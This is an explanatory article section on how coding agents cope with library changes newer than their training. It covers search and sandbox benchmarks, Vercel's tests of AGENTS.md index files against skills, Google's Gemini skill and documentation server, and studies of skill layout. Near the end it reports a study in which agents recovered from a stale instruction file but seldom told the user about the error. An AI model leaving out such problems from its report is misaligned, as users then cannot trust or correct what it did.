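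This search was easy because the index held only documents that some problem needed, but it still returned only about half of the relevant ones. A better search might raise the scores further. GPT-4.1 had done slightly better with error messages.

Misra and colleagues also tested agents, which are models that work in several steps and choose when to use a tool. These agents could search the web through DuckDuckGo, Perplexity or Google's Gemini. Some could also run their code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with the right library version. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

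| Model | Search tool | Without sandbox | With sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DuckDuckGo | 41.7 | 55.3 |
| | Perplexity | 44.1 | 51.4 |
| | Gemini | 40.0 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | DuckDuckGo | 46.0 | 49.8 |
| | Perplexity | 46.5 | 44.4 |
| | Gemini | 44.1 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | DuckDuckGo | 23.9 | 33.2 |
| | Perplexity | 33.5 | 41.5 |
| | Gemini | 25.4 | 50.0 |

Web search alone didn't help. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same with search as when it answered directly (45.1 percent). GPT-4o scored 49.1 percent when it answered directly and did far worse as a search agent. As an agent, GPT-4o called the benchmark's target functions about as often as when it answered directly, so the searches probably didn't lead it to the wrong functions. The extra steps may have hurt its answers in some other way, as the chain-of-thought format did for several models.

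The sandbox raised eight of the nine scores, by 4 to 25 points. But GPT-4o's best score as an agent, 50.0 percent, only matched its score when answering directly.

Commercial coding assistants, which had internet access and could run commands, gave mixed results. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 48.8 percent, the same as the model alone. Goose and Cline, both using GPT-4.1, scored about 55 percent, higher than GPT-4.1 answering directly but lower than GPT-4.1 with simple retrieval.

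### Changes the model does not suspect

Cipollone and colleagues argue that access to documentation may not be enough, because a model writes many library calls in one pass and looks something up only when it detects a possible mistake. If it learned an older call that still runs, nothing prompts it to search. The argument is therefore strongest for changes that cause no error, such as the one to seaborn's `bw`, and for agents that don't run their code.

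Cipollone and colleagues tested models without tools and left agents to future work, so this section is an argument rather than a finding. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, funded the study.

Research on agents gives the argument some support. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that coding agents read documentation first in only 109 (5.4 percent) of 2,034 episodes where they had to recover from a problem. They read code first in 631 and retried the same action in 404. The agents still consulted documentation 1,615 times, and 62.5 percent of those consultations were on their own initiative, mostly during routine work.

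Agents also underuse libraries they have been given. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told agents to read a library's documentation and write short programs using the library. The agents still rewrote features the library already had, and their programs were still much longer than those of experts. A more forceful prompt raised scores by a relative 23 percent, and for GPT-5.6 Luna the gain came mainly from using the library more.

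### Documentation that arrives without a search

Developers can remove the decision to search by giving the agent documentation automatically. Coding agents now get information about a library in three main ways:

- An instruction file is a text file in the project's folder, usually called `AGENTS.md` or, for Claude Code, `CLAUDE.md`. The agent's software adds it to the prompt at every step.
- A skill is a package of instructions and documentation on one subject. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, eight of the nine that support skills load only a short summary at first. The agent has to decide to open the rest.
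- A documentation server is a program that sends documentation when the agent requests it, generally through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

Vercel, the company that makes the web framework Next.js, compared skills with instruction files in January 2026. Its tests covered features of Next.js 16 that were too new for the models' training data. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* gives these results:

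| What the agent had | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| A skill with the documentation | 53% |
| The skill, and an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in `AGENTS.md` | 100% |

In 56 percent of cases, the agent never opened the skill, the failure Cipollone and colleagues describe. When instructed to open it, more than 95 percent of agents did, but the results depended on the wording. Agents told to use the skill before anything else relied on the documentation and overlooked parts of the project. In one test, they wrote the page correctly but missed a required change to the configuration file. Agents told to explore the project first made both changes.

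The agent passed every test using an index, an 8-kilobyte compressed list of the files that held the documentation for the project's version of Next.js. The index didn't include the documentation itself, so the agent still had to open the right file. Vercel also told the agent to prefer these files to what the model had learned in training. That instruction may account for part of the gain, since Vercel didn't test the index without it.

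Vercel has an interest in agents that write good Next.js code, and it chose the tests, but it had expected skills to win and published results showing the opposite. The sample is probably small, since all the published percentages fit a set of 19 tests. If so, the instruction file beat the skill with instructions by four tests, which could be chance. It beat no documentation by nine tests, which is much harder to explain by chance.

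### Newer agents on the same framework

The leaderboard on the Next.js website has results for much newer agents, some from October 2026. An agent passes a test if any of four attempts succeeds. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Without the documentation | With it, through `AGENTS.md` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 100% |
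| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 75% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (April 2026) | 43% | 75% |
| Kimi K2.5 (April 2026) | 18% | 46% |

Five current agents passed every test without the documentation, so the tests can no longer show whether the documentation helps them. These agents may have learned Next.js 16 in training, or they may be better at finding information on their own. The leaderboard results don't show which, and only the skill at finding information would carry over to the next release.

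The scoring favours the documentation somewhat. The last column adds the tests that an agent passed only with the documentation, so it cannot be lower than the column before it, even if the documentation made some answers worse. Allowing four attempts also hides errors that a user who asks once would see. But the older agents lose marks for tests they never ran. Eight of them score exactly 75 percent with the documentation, which may mean they passed every test they attempted.

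Vercel has changed its product in line with its results. Projects created with Next.js 16.2 or later include an `AGENTS.md` file by default because, according to Vercel, agents often fail to recognise when they should search. From version 16.3, Next.js writes the note automatically when it detects a coding agent. The note begins "This is NOT the Next.js you know" and directs the agent to the guides for the installed version before it writes code. Vercel has retired the skills that only supplied knowledge and removed the documentation tools from its MCP server, but it keeps skills for tasks with many steps, such as moving a project to a new feature.

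These results weaken the argument by Cipollone and colleagues when an agent is working with a single framework whose makers supply such a file, because the agent doesn't have to suspect a change if every prompt contains a warning about it. The approach is harder to extend to a whole project, which may depend on hundreds of packages. At 8 kilobytes each, the indexes for a hundred libraries would add 800 kilobytes to every prompt. Someone still has to choose which libraries get an index, and the agent has to suspect changes in the others on its own.

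### Google's tests of a skill and a documentation server

Google's Gemini models also learn little in training about the latest software development kits (SDKs), the libraries for using Gemini. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) describes a skill that lists the current models and SDKs, shows basic sample code and links to the documentation. Schmid and McDonald tested it with 117 requests for Python or TypeScript code.

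Without the skill, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash succeeded on 6.8 percent of the requests. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap* reports that the skill raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 28.2 to 96.6 percent. The older 2.5 models improved much less, and Schmid and McDonald attribute the difference to the newer models' stronger reasoning.

An answer failed if it used one of the old SDKs, but code that used the new SDK wrongly could still count as a success. The score is therefore closer to the rate at which the models adopted the new SDK than to the rate at which they wrote working code. Schmid and McDonald work for Google, which made the models and wants programmers to use its current SDK.

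Agents opened this skill far more readily than Vercel's. One likely reason is that the model had only two tools, one to open a skill and one to download pages, and every request concerned the skill's subject. An agent in a real project has many other tools and files to choose from.

Google later combined the skill with a documentation server. *Improve coding agents' performance with Gemini API Docs MCP and Agent Skills* reports a pass rate of 96.3 percent, with 63 percent fewer tokens per correct answer than the model alone. The skill without the server did at least as well on pass rate with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two tests may have used different models or requests.

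The token savings come largely from getting more answers right. Raising accuracy from 28.2 percent, which Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved alone, to 96.3 percent would cut the tokens per correct answer by 71 percent if answers stayed the same length. A cut of only 63 percent would mean each answer used about a quarter more tokens than before.

### Guidance that is unused, badly arranged or out of date

How a skill arranges its material also affects the result. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) tests agents on a company's specialised programming language, using several versions of the same skill. In one rewrite, the developers cut the opening page from 830 to 461 lines and split the reference material into 49 files instead of 41, while keeping its total length almost the same. The agents' programs compiled more often afterwards. Both versions included a language server, which can check code as an agent writes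 it, but no agent used it on any of the 100 tasks.

Supplied documentation can go out of date, just as training data does. Schmid and McDonald point out that users have to update skills by hand, so old ones may remain in their projects and do harm. The Next.js approach avoids this by taking documentation from the installed version of the framework, but many instruction files are notes that a project's programmers wrote once.

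*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested what agents do when an instruction file describes a folder layout that no longer exists. The agents usually recovered within a few steps, often by searching for the right folder. They seldom mentioned the mistake to the user, and none corrected the file or recommended a correction. They had been told to fix a fault in the code, not to maintain the file, but the next agent would have run into the same error.

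An agent can tell that the file is wrong when a folder it lists is missing. If a stale note recommends seaborn's `bw` parameter, the agent would have no such sign while the old parameter still works, and both its training and its instructions would lead it toward the outdated call.
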